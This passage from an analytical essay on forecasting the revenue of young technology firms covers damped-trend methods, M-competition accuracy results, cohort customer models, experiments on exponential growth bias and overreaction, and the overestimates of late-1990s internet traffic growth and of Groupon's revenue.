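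| Quarters ahead | Damped growth rate | Revenue, damped ($ million) | Revenue, constant 20% growth ($ million) | Revenue, linear trend ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 12.8% | 13.1 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 14.4 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 15.6 | 20.7 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 16.6 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| 6 | 5.2% | 17.5 | 29.9 | 20.0 |
| 7 | 4.2% | 18.2 | 35.8 | 21.7 |
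| 8 | 3.4% | 18.8 | 43.0 | 23.3 |

After two years, the damped forecast is less than half the undamped one. Its growth rates shrink so fast that forecast revenue never passes $21.5 million. This ceiling depends heavily on the damping parameter φ. With φ at 0.9, the two-year forecast is $26.2 million and the ceiling is about $56 million.

Gardner explains φ through an older idea that a series consists of stretches of steady trend that end abruptly. The average stretch lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods, which is nine when φ is 0.9, four when it is 0.8 and one when it is 0.5.

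The damped path is a compromise between very different futures, and a single firm may not follow anything like it. Suppose, as a simplification, that each quarter the firm has an 80% chance of growing by another 20% and a 20% chance of never growing again. After eight quarters, its median revenue is $17.3 million and its average revenue is $21.1 million, so the damped forecast of $18.8 million is between the two. But the firm has a 17% chance of growing every quarter and reaching $43.0 million.

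### The M-competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the M-competitions, which compare forecasting methods on thousands of real time series. The first had 1,001 series, the third (M3) had 3,003, and the fourth (M4) had 100,000. M4 entrants forecast yearly series six years ahead and quarterly series eight quarters ahead. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' account, compares 61 methods. The table gives the published average sMAPE for some of them.

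| Method in M4 | Yearly series | Quarterly series |
|---|---|---|
| No change, apart from any seasonal pattern | 16.3% | 11.0% |
| Simple smoothing | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| Linear trend | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Damped trend | 15.2% | 10.2% |
| Average of the three smoothing methods | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| Theta | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Winning entry | 13.2% | 9.7% |

On yearly series, extending the trend in a straight line was no more accurate than assuming no change. Damping the trend cut the error by about 7% on yearly series and 6% on quarterly ones.

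The Theta method, which won M3, is also conservative. According to Gardner, it is equivalent to simple smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line through the data, so it discards half the historical trend. In a recalculation of M3, *The Optimised Theta Method* (2015) ranked Theta first overall and the damped trend second. But the damped trend did much better than Theta on a set of telecommunications data.

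Averaging several methods usually helps, because their errors partly cancel. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations. The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Its sMAPE was nearly 10% lower than that of the three-method average in the table. A plain average can also do well. When the statistician Hyndman recalculated the M3 results, two automatic methods had errors of 13.07% and 13.57%, and the average of their forecasts had an error of 12.77%.

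Average scores hide large differences between series. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) reports that Theta's error on M4's yearly series had a mean of 14.6% and a median of 9.2%, so a minority of series with very large errors pulled up the mean. Automatic exponential smoothing had a lower median (9.0%) but a higher mean (15.4%). It did slightly better on the typical series but worse on the hard ones, which are probably most like the revenue records of young technology firms.

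Small differences in accuracy between methods mean little, because a method's score can change with the software used. When *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) repeated the M4 calculations with different software, the MASE on yearly series changed by 5.6% for the linear trend method and 3.7% for the damped trend method.

### How far the test series resemble a young technology firm

*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) lists the shortest quarterly series as 18 quarters in the first M competition and 24 in both M3 and M4. The organisers hid eight of those quarters, so entrants had at least 10 quarters of data in the first competition and at least 16 in M3 and M4, which is still more than six quarters. The same list includes a competition on tourism demand, with yearly series as short as 11 years, in which few methods beat a forecast of no change.

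The typical series in M4 also grew far more slowly than the revenue of a fast-growing firm. A forecast of no change had an average error of 16% over six years, which is the error it would make on a series growing steadily by about 5% a year. For a firm that doubled its revenue every year, the error would be 150%. The series come from demography, finance, industry and economics, and only 6,538 of the 23,000 yearly ones are microeconomic. Each series also had to last long enough to be included, which adds the survivorship bias that affects samples of firms.

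The linear trend in these competitions also forecasts less growth than a constant percentage rate does. In the earlier example, the linear trend reached $23.3 million after two years, while 20% growth reached $43.0 million. The competitions show that damping improves on a straight line, but they do not directly test damping against compound growth. Damping should matter more for compound growth, which overshoots much further when a spurt ends, but forecasters have to infer this from other evidence.

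### Pretrained forecasting models

Developers have recently built forecasting models that work somewhat like large language models. They train a neural network on a huge collection of time series, and the network then forecasts a new series without being fitted to it. In principle this suits short records, because the model can use patterns it learned from other series.

*Foundation or Formula?* (October 2026) compared Google's TimesFM-3 and other pretrained models with older methods on 1,000 of M4's monthly series, forecasting 18 months ahead. The score was the overall weighted average, which combines sMAPE and MASE. Lower is better, and a forecast of no change apart from seasonal variation scores 1. Four entries from the 2018 M4 competition beat every pretrained model, and the best of them scored 0.831. Theta and the three-method average were 7% to 9% better than the no-change forecast.

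The four entries had an advantage because their developers had tuned them for this competition. Because the sample was small, their scores also differed from the published ones by up to 0.03, which is as large as the gaps between the entries' scores. The test is weak evidence about forecasts for a firm with six quarters of revenue, because M4's monthly series have at least 42 months of history. Pretrained models may still be useful for such firms, but showing this would require a back-test on the revenue of many young firms, including ones that failed.

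### The case for conservative forecasts

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, argue that forecasters should be conservative, meaning consistent with everything already known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They derive 28 guidelines from this rule. Of the 105 papers they found with relevant experiments, 102 supported the guidelines. They estimate that ignoring a single guideline raises forecast error by more than 40% on average.

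The advice to damp trends in variable or unstable series has some of the best support. Damping reduced the error by an average of 12% across the eight papers that measured its effect, and one of the eight found no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend shrinking seasonal factors towards 1 when there are few years of data, which reduced errors by 15% in two papers.

Another guideline, which applies directly to young firms, is to damp the trend towards zero and average it with trends from similar cases when the forecast covers a longer period than the record. The evidence is a single study of new pharmaceutical products with 13 weeks of sales data. In that study, forecasting the first year's sales from the average growth of similar products gave an error 43% lower than that of a standard marketing model.

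Damping the growth rate towards zero implies that the firm will eventually stop growing, and most firms do not. A forecaster can instead damp only the part of the growth rate above the average for similar firms, which in the previous section was 21% a year, or 4.9% a quarter, for the smallest size group. For the firm with $10 million of quarterly revenue, a φ of 0.8 then gives a forecast of $23.3 million after two years instead of $18.8 million.

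A conservative forecast, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, is not always a low one. They cite Moore's law, by which computer performance has doubled roughly every two years for half a century. Damping that trend would have contradicted the evidence. They also do not recommend damping when something, such as a greatly improved product, should speed growth up. This exception is hard to apply, because nearly every fast-growing firm claims to have such a product.

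Other forecasters accept the general idea but object to applying the rules mechanically. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) argue in *Is there a Golden Rule?* that the rule suits the average situation, but that no single way of extrapolating works for every problem. Gardner finds the guideline on short records too cautious. He makes long-range forecasts of how many frequent-flyer miles customers will redeem, and mergers and rule changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth.

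Gardner prefers to estimate the damping parameter φ from the data. The damped-trend method, fitted to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, damped the trend in 84% of them and left it undamped in about 12%. But a forecaster cannot tell a φ of 0.8 from one of 0.95 using a young firm's few uneven growth rates. The value has to come from other firms, which in practice makes φ another way of applying a base rate.

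### What damping costs when growth persists

Gardner concedes that the damped trend may forecast too little for series with strong trends. If the $10 million firm keeps growing by 20% a quarter for two years, the damped forecast of $18.8 million is 56% too low. If growth stops immediately, the damped forecast is 88% too high and the undamped one is 330% too high.

The damped forecast has an sMAPE of 78% if growth persists and 61% if it stops. The undamped forecast has an sMAPE of 0% if growth persists and 125% if it stops. If these were the only two possibilities, the undamped forecast would have the lower expected error only if growth had more than about a 45% chance of persisting for the whole two years. Few firms' growth is that likely to persist, which is why damping gives lower errors on average.

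The result would change if one error did more harm than the other. A lender, which is hurt more by forecasts that are too high, would damp the trend even when growth has a good chance of lasting. A firm that fears running short of computing capacity might not. Either could plan for both growth that lasts and growth that fades, instead of a single path between them.

### Forecasting from customers

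Forecasters can often split revenue into parts that are easier to forecast, rather than extrapolating it as a single series. Armstrong and colleagues describe a test on twelve yearly series, including airline revenues and computer sales. For the nine series that met conditions set in advance, forecasting the parts separately reduced the error by 64%.

For a firm with repeat customers, the natural parts are cohorts, the groups of customers who first bought in the same period. Revenue in period t is the sum over all cohorts of

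customers gained × share still with the firm in period t × spending per customer in period t.

The calculation needs a forecast for each of the three factors, and the share of customers who stay is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose that half of 100 new customers leave at a rate of 40% a year and the other half at 5%. After one year 77.5 customers remain, after two years 63.1 and after three years 53.7. The yearly retention rate rises from 77.5% to 81% and then 85% because the first group shrinks faster, although no individual has become more loyal. A forecaster who assumed a constant 77.5% would expect only 46.5 customers after three years.

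*Valuing subscription-based businesses using publicly disclosed customer data* (McCarthy, Fader and Hardie, 2017) presents a model of this kind that outsiders can fit to published quarterly figures. The model allows customers to differ in how readily they join and leave, treats lost customers as potential customers again, and adjusts for seasons and recessions. It describes spending per subscriber with a separate trend.

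One test of a customer model used quarterly customer numbers from 1996 to early 2015 for Dish Network, an American satellite television company. The model was fitted to the data available at each of 60 successive dates and used to forecast the next two years. Its average percentage error was 8.2% one quarter ahead and 16.0% eight quarters ahead. The better of two earlier customer models had errors of 14.7% and 22.9% over the same periods. The other, which assumed constant retention, had errors of 26.0% and 55.8%.

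This is good evidence that modelling differences between customers helps, but it has weaknesses. The published table gives identical errors for customers gained, customers lost and total customers, which is probably a mistake, since a firm's total normally changes much more smoothly than its gains. The test scored forecasts of customer numbers, not revenue. Only three of the 60 forecasts used twelve quarters of data or fewer, so the averages mostly describe forecasts for a company with a long record.

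McCarthy, Fader and Hardie also applied the model to Sirius XM, a satellite radio company that was still growing. They valued its shares at $4.24 when the market price was $3.90, and Dish's at $64.62 when the price was $66.38. These close matches are encouraging, but a valuation can match the market price even if both rest on wrong revenue forecasts.

Shops' revenue is harder to forecast because their customers stop buying without cancelling anything. McCarthy and Fader extended the approach to such firms in *Customer-Based Corporate Valuation for Publicly Traded Noncontractual Firms* (2018), using the online retailers Overstock and Wayfair. According to Emory Business' *New research method evaluates financial health of companies* (2018), Wayfair's shares fell 9% the day after McCarthy's analysis became public, with no other news about the company. The fall shows that investors took the analysis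 seriously, but it does not show that the forecasts were accurate.

### Steady growth from weakening cohorts

Total revenue can grow smoothly while each new cohort loses customers faster than the last. In the next table, an invented firm charges every customer the same price, and its revenue grows by exactly 50% a year. It keeps 90% of its first cohort each year, but only 80% of the second, 70% of the third and so on.

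| Year the customers joined | Share kept each year | Year 1 ($ million) | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 80% | | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 70% | | | 9.6 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 60% | | | | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 50% | | | | | 26.7 |
| Total revenue | | 10.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 50.6 |

On a logarithmic chart, the firm's revenue totals form a straight line, and a statistical model fitted to them would predict $75.9 million for year 6, with a prediction interval of zero width. But the firm keeps only $30.8 million of its year 5 revenue, so to reach that forecast it would need $45.2 million from new customers, 69% more than in year 5. If it gained only as many new customers as in year 5, revenue would be $57.5 million and growth would drop from 50% to 14%.

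A forecaster who could see the cohorts would notice the trouble by year 3 or 4. Even then, the newest cohort's 50% retention rate would be a guess, because those customers have not yet had a chance to leave. They bring in more than half of year 5's revenue. In any firm that grows this fast, the newest customers matter most to the forecast but have the shortest history.

In *Linking the Value of Customers to Enterprise Value*, McCarthy, Skiera and Fader describe a retailer whose revenue keeps growing while the share of new customers who buy again within a year falls from 40% to 30%. They also cite McCarthy's 2017 analysis of the meal-kit company Blue Apron, which pointed to weak customer retention and rising marketing costs shortly before the company went public. Its shares later lost more than 90% of their value. This is one well-known success, so it does not show how often such warnings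 are right.

### When firms disclose too little

Most young firms do not publish cohort figures, and the totals they publish can fit very different businesses. Suppose two firms each go from 1,000 to 1,200 customers in a quarter. One gained 250 and lost 50, and the other gained 450 and lost 250. If each gains half as many new customers next quarter and loses customers at the same rate, the first will have 1,265 customers and the second 1,125. An outsider who knows only the totals would make the same forecast for both.

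Even large listed companies leave gaps in their customer data. Dish did not report how many customers it gained until it had been operating for seven quarters. Sirius XM's two predecessors started selling in 2001 and 2002, but figures for paying customers first appeared in 2008, after the two merged, so almost half of the record was missing. McCarthy, Fader and Hardie had to estimate the missing quarters from the later ones.

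Companies also define the same measures differently. Dish warned in its 2014 annual report that it knew of no uniform standard for calculating average revenue per user. McCarthy, Skiera and Fader found that Warby Parker and Allbirds, which sell glasses and shoes, both reported a "contribution margin", but only one deducted the running costs of its shops.

The model also assumes that subscribers pay roughly the same amount. This fails for a firm that charges by usage, where one customer may spend thousands of times as much as another and can cut its spending by 90% without leaving. Such a firm can report high customer retention while its revenue falls. A forecaster would need data on spending by cohort, or at least the largest customers' share of revenue.

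McCarthy told Emory Business that accurate predictions need about three years of data, or less if a firm publishes many customer figures each quarter. A firm with six quarters of accounts and no customer figures provides almost no data that a cohort model can use, so the forecaster has to extrapolate total revenue.

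## How people extrapolate growth: experiments and analysts' records

Even a formal forecast, such as a damped trend, depends on judgement, because people choose the method, set the damping parameter and decide whether the result looks plausible. Many revenue forecasts use no formal method. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people extend a series by judgement. In some experiments people forecast far too little growth, and in others they rely too much on the latest figure. Stock analysts have long been too optimistic about companies whose profits have grown quickly.

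### Underestimating compound growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat compound growth as more linear than it is. In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five successive values of an index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for a later value. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five periods later the index would reach about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

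A simple model describes the answers. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people extend it as if each step multiplied the last figure by

αe^(βb),

where β is the share of the growth exponent that they take into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, as Timmers and Wagenaar report in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, a person would multiply 148 by 1.22 five times and forecast about 400.

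In one experiment, extra data points made people's forecasts of exponential growth worse. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, gave 128 psychology students 20 seconds for each problem. All the students saw the same curves, but some were given three numbers from each curve and others five or seven. Students given seven numbers gave answers about a third as high as those given three. Wagenaar and Timmers suggested that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the numbers are closer together in time. If so, a firm's growth may look slower in monthly figures than in quarterly ones.

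The students were instructed to assume that growth would continue unhindered, so their errors were in arithmetic rather than in judging whether growth would last.

Similar errors appear in household finance. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might answer 20%. The true rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays back part of the loan every month. Households that underestimated the rate by more borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between them.

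Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, treat the bias as a matter of degree. If something grows at a rate g for t periods, a person expects it to multiply by

(1 + θg)ᵗ + (1 − θ)gt,

where θ is 1 for someone who compounds correctly and 0 for someone who adds the same amount every period. For a firm with $10 million of quarterly revenue and growth of 20% a quarter, the forecast after two years is $43.0 million if θ is 1, $29.4 million if θ is 0.5 and $26.0 million if θ is 0. In a paid test on a representative sample of Americans, Levy and Tasoff estimated that about a third of people had a θ of 0.

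### Experiments during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on growth that people were living through. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

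Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how many cases a country with 974 would have after 30 days. They gave about 110 people the speed of growth as a daily percentage and gave about as many the doubling time instead.

| Growth described as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who showed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
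| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The error grows with total compounding. At 9% a day, cases multiply by 13 in a month, and the median answer was too low by a factor of 2.6. At 26% a day, they multiply by about 1,000, and the median was too low by a factor of 67. A firm that grows by 20% a quarter multiplies its revenue by only 4.3 in two years, so guesses about it should be off by a smaller factor.

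People did even worse when estimating the effect of a slowdown. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid if growth fell from 26% to 9% a day. The median answer was 8,600, and the correct one was 986,330. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), they compared each person's answer to this question with the difference between that person's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. Depending on the wording, 66% to 76% of people gave an answer smaller than that difference. A revenue forecaster may likewise underestimate the effect of a change in the growth rate. If the $10 million firm's growth drops from 20% to 10% a quarter, its revenue after two years is $21.4 million instead of $43.0 million.

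### Forecasts from charts

In another kind of experiment, people see a chart of a noisy series and forecast its next few values, with no assurance that the trend will continue. In studies by Eggleton (1982) and by Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), people tended to damp the trend, forecasting below a rising trend line and above a falling one.

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three possible reasons why people damp trends. People might start from the last point on the chart and adjust too little for the trend, drift towards the average of the trends they had seen earlier in the experiment, or have learned from everyday life that most trends weaken. The experiments ruled out the first explanation, because people exaggerated shallow trends, which too little adjustment cannot produce. Forecasts did depend on the other series people had seen, but people also damped steep trends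 when they made only one forecast. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect trends like those they usually meet.

On this account, damping is often sensible. Real exponential growth usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, and damped methods beat straight-line ones in the M-competitions. But the habit comes from ordinary trends, so it will mislead forecasters about the rare firm that keeps growing unusually fast. Damping also does not appear in every task. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. Their forecasts were accurate and largely unbiased for straight-line trends but too low for noisy exponential ones.

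### Overreaction to the latest figure

People make the opposite error when a series has no trend. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, asked people to forecast random series of the form

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + eₜ₊₁,

where e is a random shock and ρ, the persistence, is the share of the latest value that carries over to the next period. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk. If ρ is 0, the latest value says nothing about the next. The average value is zero, so the best forecast is ρ times the latest value.

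In the main experiment, Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people online and assigned each to a series with one of six values of ρ, which measures persistence. Participants saw 40 past values, then made forecasts for 40 more rounds and were paid more for accurate ones. When ρ was 0.6 they forecast as if it were 0.85, and when it was 0 they forecast as if it were 0.45. After a value of 50 in a series with no persistence, the average person expected the next value to be about 22, when the best forecast was zero. For a random walk, where ρ is 1, the forecasts were about right.

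Participants overreacted more when forecasting further ahead. Overreaction was no smaller among 204 engineering and computer science students at MIT, even when the researchers told them the form of the equation that generated the series. Afrouzi and colleagues argue that people judge a series' long-run average from whatever comes to mind most easily, which is mainly the latest value. Two further tests support this. Overreaction fell when the screen showed a red line at zero, and when participants had to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before making a forecast.

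Economists still disagree about why people overreact. In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (2025, revised July 2026), Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo test rival explanations in the laboratory, including overconfidence in private information and mistaken beliefs about persistence. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) propose a theory in which people overreact more to weaker signals and at longer horizons, and are also too sure of their forecasts. If this theory is right, a three-year forecast from one month's run rate should be especially prone to overreaction, because it combines a weak signal with a long horizon.

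### Analysts' long-term growth forecasts

Stock analysts publish forecasts of how fast a company's earnings per share will grow over the next three to five years. La Porta (1996) found that shares with the highest forecasts later earned much lower returns than shares with the lowest. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with twenty more years of data in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*. They sorted American shares into ten groups by forecast growth each December from 1981 to 2015, with about 236 companies in each group.

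Analysts expected earnings to grow by 38% a year in the top group and 4% a year in the bottom group. Over the following year, the top group's shares returned 3% and the bottom group's 15%. Earnings per share in the top group had risen by 56% in the three years before the sorting. Growth then slowed, and analysts cut their forecasts, most sharply in the first year. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that analysts react to news about twice as strongly as they should.

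Bordalo and colleagues explain this with the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a type. Suppose that 1 young company in 100 will become another Google, that 80% of future Googles grow rapidly at first, and that 10% of other companies do too. Rapid early growth then raises the chance that a company is the next Google from 1% to about 7.5%. An analyst who notices mainly how well the company fits the type might put the chance at 20%. Rapid growth is evidence, and Bordalo and colleagues found that future stars were concentrated in the top group, but analysts exaggerated how many there were.

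This evidence comes closest to the case of a young technology firm. Companies in the top group had been listed for an average of 6.8 years, compared with 27.5 in the bottom group, and 31% of the top group were making losses. But the forecasts were for earnings, which are more erratic than revenue. Chan and colleagues found that growth in sales persists more than growth in earnings. They also found analysts' earnings forecasts too optimistic and of little predictive value. The low share returns are weaker evidence of overoptimism than the forecast errors, because the gap in returns is no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for companies' profitability.

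Analysts behave differently when they forecast the next quarter. Afrouzi and colleagues found that when analysts raised a sales forecast, they raised it too little for most companies, though they came closer to overreacting when a company's sales growth was less persistent. An average of many forecasts can also lag behind the news. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that individual forecasters of economic data usually overreact, but that their average forecast adjusts too slowly because each forecaster has seen only some of the news.

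### The law of small numbers

People also expect a small sample to resemble the population it comes from much more closely than it does. Tversky and Kahneman (1971) named this error in *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, a play on the law of large numbers, which says that the averages of large samples are reliable. They asked research psychologists to imagine a statistically significant result from 20 people and estimate the chance that a further 10 people would also give a significant result. The median answer was 85%, but the true chance was about 48%. A revenue forecaster with this belief treats the average of five quarterly growth rates as the firm's true rate and overlooks the estimation error that makes forecasts from a short record uncertain.

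Rabin (2002), in *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, showed that believing luck evens out over short periods can lead to two opposite mistakes. Someone who is sure that a firm's normal growth is 15% a quarter will expect a weak quarter after two strong ones. Someone who does not know the normal rate will think three strong quarters are too many to be luck and conclude too readily that the firm is exceptional. By chance alone, growth would be above its median for three quarters in a row one time in eight.

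Afrouzi and colleagues found no sign of such reasoning in their experiment. But their participants first saw 40 past values, enough to estimate the pattern well, so the result has little bearing on how people read a record of six quarters.

### Why the findings differ

The studies set people different tasks, as the table shows.

| Evidence | What people saw | What they forecast | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
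| Growth-bias experiments | Smooth, very fast growth that they were told would continue | A level several periods ahead | Far too low |
| Chart forecasts | A noisy trend | The next few levels | Below a rising trend |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | Random movement around a fixed average | A level one to ten periods ahead | Too close to the latest value |
| Analysts, next quarter | Company accounts and news | Sales | Too small a response to news |
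| Analysts, long term | Company accounts and news | A growth rate for three to five years | Too high for fast growers |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what people were asked to forecast. A forecast that stays too close to the latest revenue is too low if revenue is climbing, while one that stays too close to the latest growth rate is too high if that rate was unusually fast. Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2007), in *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, tested whether the quantity matters by showing about 250 German students the same charts of share prices. Students asked to forecast prices expected trends to reverse, while those asked to forecast returns expected them to continue.

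For most firms, growth in one year is a poor guide to growth in the next, and people overreact most to series with little persistence, especially when forecasting several periods ahead. Participants in the experiments earned more for accuracy, whereas an analyst may publish a high forecast to stay on good terms with a company's managers. That incentive could explain some of the optimism in analysts' forecasts, but not the overreaction in the laboratory.

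A forecaster can make both errors at once. Suppose a firm's growth varies independently from quarter to quarter around an average of 15%, and the latest quarter's growth was 25%. The best forecast is 15% growth per quarter, which takes quarterly revenue from $10 million to $30.6 million in two years. A forecaster who carries over 45% of the latest surprise, as people did in the experiment, expects 19.5% growth per quarter. If that forecaster also fails to compound, the forecast is $25.6 million, or 16% too low. Compounding the 19.5% in a spreadsheet raises the forecast to $41.6 million, or 36% too high.

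Overreaction is probably a more important error than exponential growth bias in professional forecasts of technology revenue, since professionals use spreadsheets to calculate compound growth. Exponential growth bias more plausibly affects people who judge the forecasts by eye, such as a lender or board member who rejects a correct projection because the final figure looks absurd. Trend damping could have the same effect. None of these experiments used the revenue of young firms, so the size of either error among people who forecast it is unknown.

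### Remedies

Changing how growth is presented can reduce exponential growth bias. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 people charts of an epidemic and found that forecasts were much too low on an ordinary scale and more accurate on a logarithmic one. Ciccione and colleagues also found that a logarithmic scale helped, as did knowledge of mathematics. But according to *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, either scale can mislead in the wrong context, and in Levy and Tasoff's test a simple graph did not reduce the bias.

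People extrapolate growth better from doubling times than from percentages, as Schonger and Sele's results show. Growth of 20% a quarter means that revenue doubles about every 3.8 quarters, so two years contain roughly two doublings. Timmers and Wagenaar reversed the series, so that students extrapolated a falling number. The typical student extrapolated as if the exponent were 54% to 65% of its true value, and the best quarter of the students were accurate. Similarly, a firm with $10 million of quarterly revenue takes nine days to earn $1 million, and after two years of 20% quarterly growth it would take about two days. That fall is easier to believe than a fourfold rise in revenue.

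Breaking the problem into steps gives mixed results. Lammers and colleagues reduced the bias by supplying intermediate arithmetic (*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, 2021). But Wagenaar and Timmers report that asking people to extrapolate intuitively one year at a time had not helped, because they applied the same growth factor at every step and it was too small. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that how much people would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would improve their answers (*Misperception of Exponential Growth*, 2019).

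All these remedies correct the compounding but don't change the growth rate people assume. Asking for a growth rate instead of a revenue figure also avoids the arithmetic, but Glaser and colleagues' results suggest that it encourages people to assume the latest rate will continue.

Overreaction needs a different remedy, such as a reminder of the longer record. The red line in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment was an easy way to provide one. The private equity investors who lowered their forecasts after listing the returns on similar deals had much the same kind of reminder. A firm with six quarters of revenue has no long-run average to mark on its chart, so the line would have to show how fast comparable firms grew from the same size.

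## Software and platform companies whose early growth misled forecasters

Some forecasters working from the real records of fast-growing technology businesses assumed that a spurt would continue, but it soon ended. Others expected growth to slow years before it did.

### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

In 1998 the US Department of Commerce report *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or multiplying by about 12.5 a year. It credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. The estimate measured traffic rather than revenue, but telephone and cable companies used traffic to forecast demand for the lines they were laying.

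Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, checked the Commerce Department's figure for traffic growth. Because carriers published few statistics, the two AT&T researchers estimated traffic from the public exchange points where networks meet, individual carriers' statements and the capacity of the lines. They found that traffic grew by about 100% a year in the early 1990s, about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 together, and about 100% again in 1997. They traced the department's figure to a report whose data included the spurt but ended in 1996, before growth slowed.

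The table compares the later estimates from *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) with two projections from the end of 1996. Traffic on American long-distance networks is in terabytes a month.

| December | Estimated traffic | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 | 6,000 |
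| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3.0 million | 12,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million | 24,000 |

After four years, the popular claim overestimated traffic by a factor of more than 1,000. The longer record would also have misled a forecaster in 1994. Traffic had doubled every year since 1990 and reached 16.3 terabytes a month. Extending that growth to 2000 gives about 1,040 terabytes a month, roughly a twentieth to a thirtieth of the actual figure. The 1995–96 spurt permanently raised the level of traffic but did not change its long-run growth rate, so the best forecast from 1996 applied the old rate to the new level.

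Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic did not keep doubling every three months through 2000. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, which was building a fibre network, still cited the rapid doubling as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand.

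Ten years later, Odlyzko summarized network engineers' recollections in *off-topic* and looked at why the claim had survived. Engineers who had joined the industry late or worked for small providers tended to believe it, because their own traffic had sometimes grown that fast. Experienced engineers at large carriers knew it was false but rarely contradicted it in public. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague, and the belief helped others win larger budgets. The slowdown in 1997 was partly due to a shortage of equipment and lines. Carriers then caught up by adding capacity very quickly in 1997 and 1998, which seemed to confirm the claim.

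Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecommunications crash of 2000 to investors' discovery that existing and planned capacity far exceeded demand. Even forecasters who predicted traffic correctly would have overstated revenue if they assumed it would grow as fast as traffic. By Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, WorldCom, which owned UUNET, increased its revenue from business internet connections by 56% in 2000, from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion, while traffic roughly doubled.

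### Groupon before and after its share listing

Groupon, founded in 2008, emailed subscribers discount vouchers for restaurants, spas and other local businesses, and shared the proceeds with those businesses. When it filed to go public in June 2011, it counted everything customers paid as revenue. In September it switched to counting only the part it kept. The change cut its reported revenue from $713 million to $313 million for 2010, and from $1.5 billion to $688 million for the first half of 2011 (CNNMoney, 2011).

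| Quarter | Revenue as first filed ($ million) | Net revenue ($ million) | Sequential growth in net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2010 | 397 | 172 | |
| First, 2011 | 645 | 295 | 72% |
| Second, 2011 | 878 | 393 | 33% |
| Third, 2011 | | 430 | 10% |
| Fourth, 2011 | | 492 | 14% |

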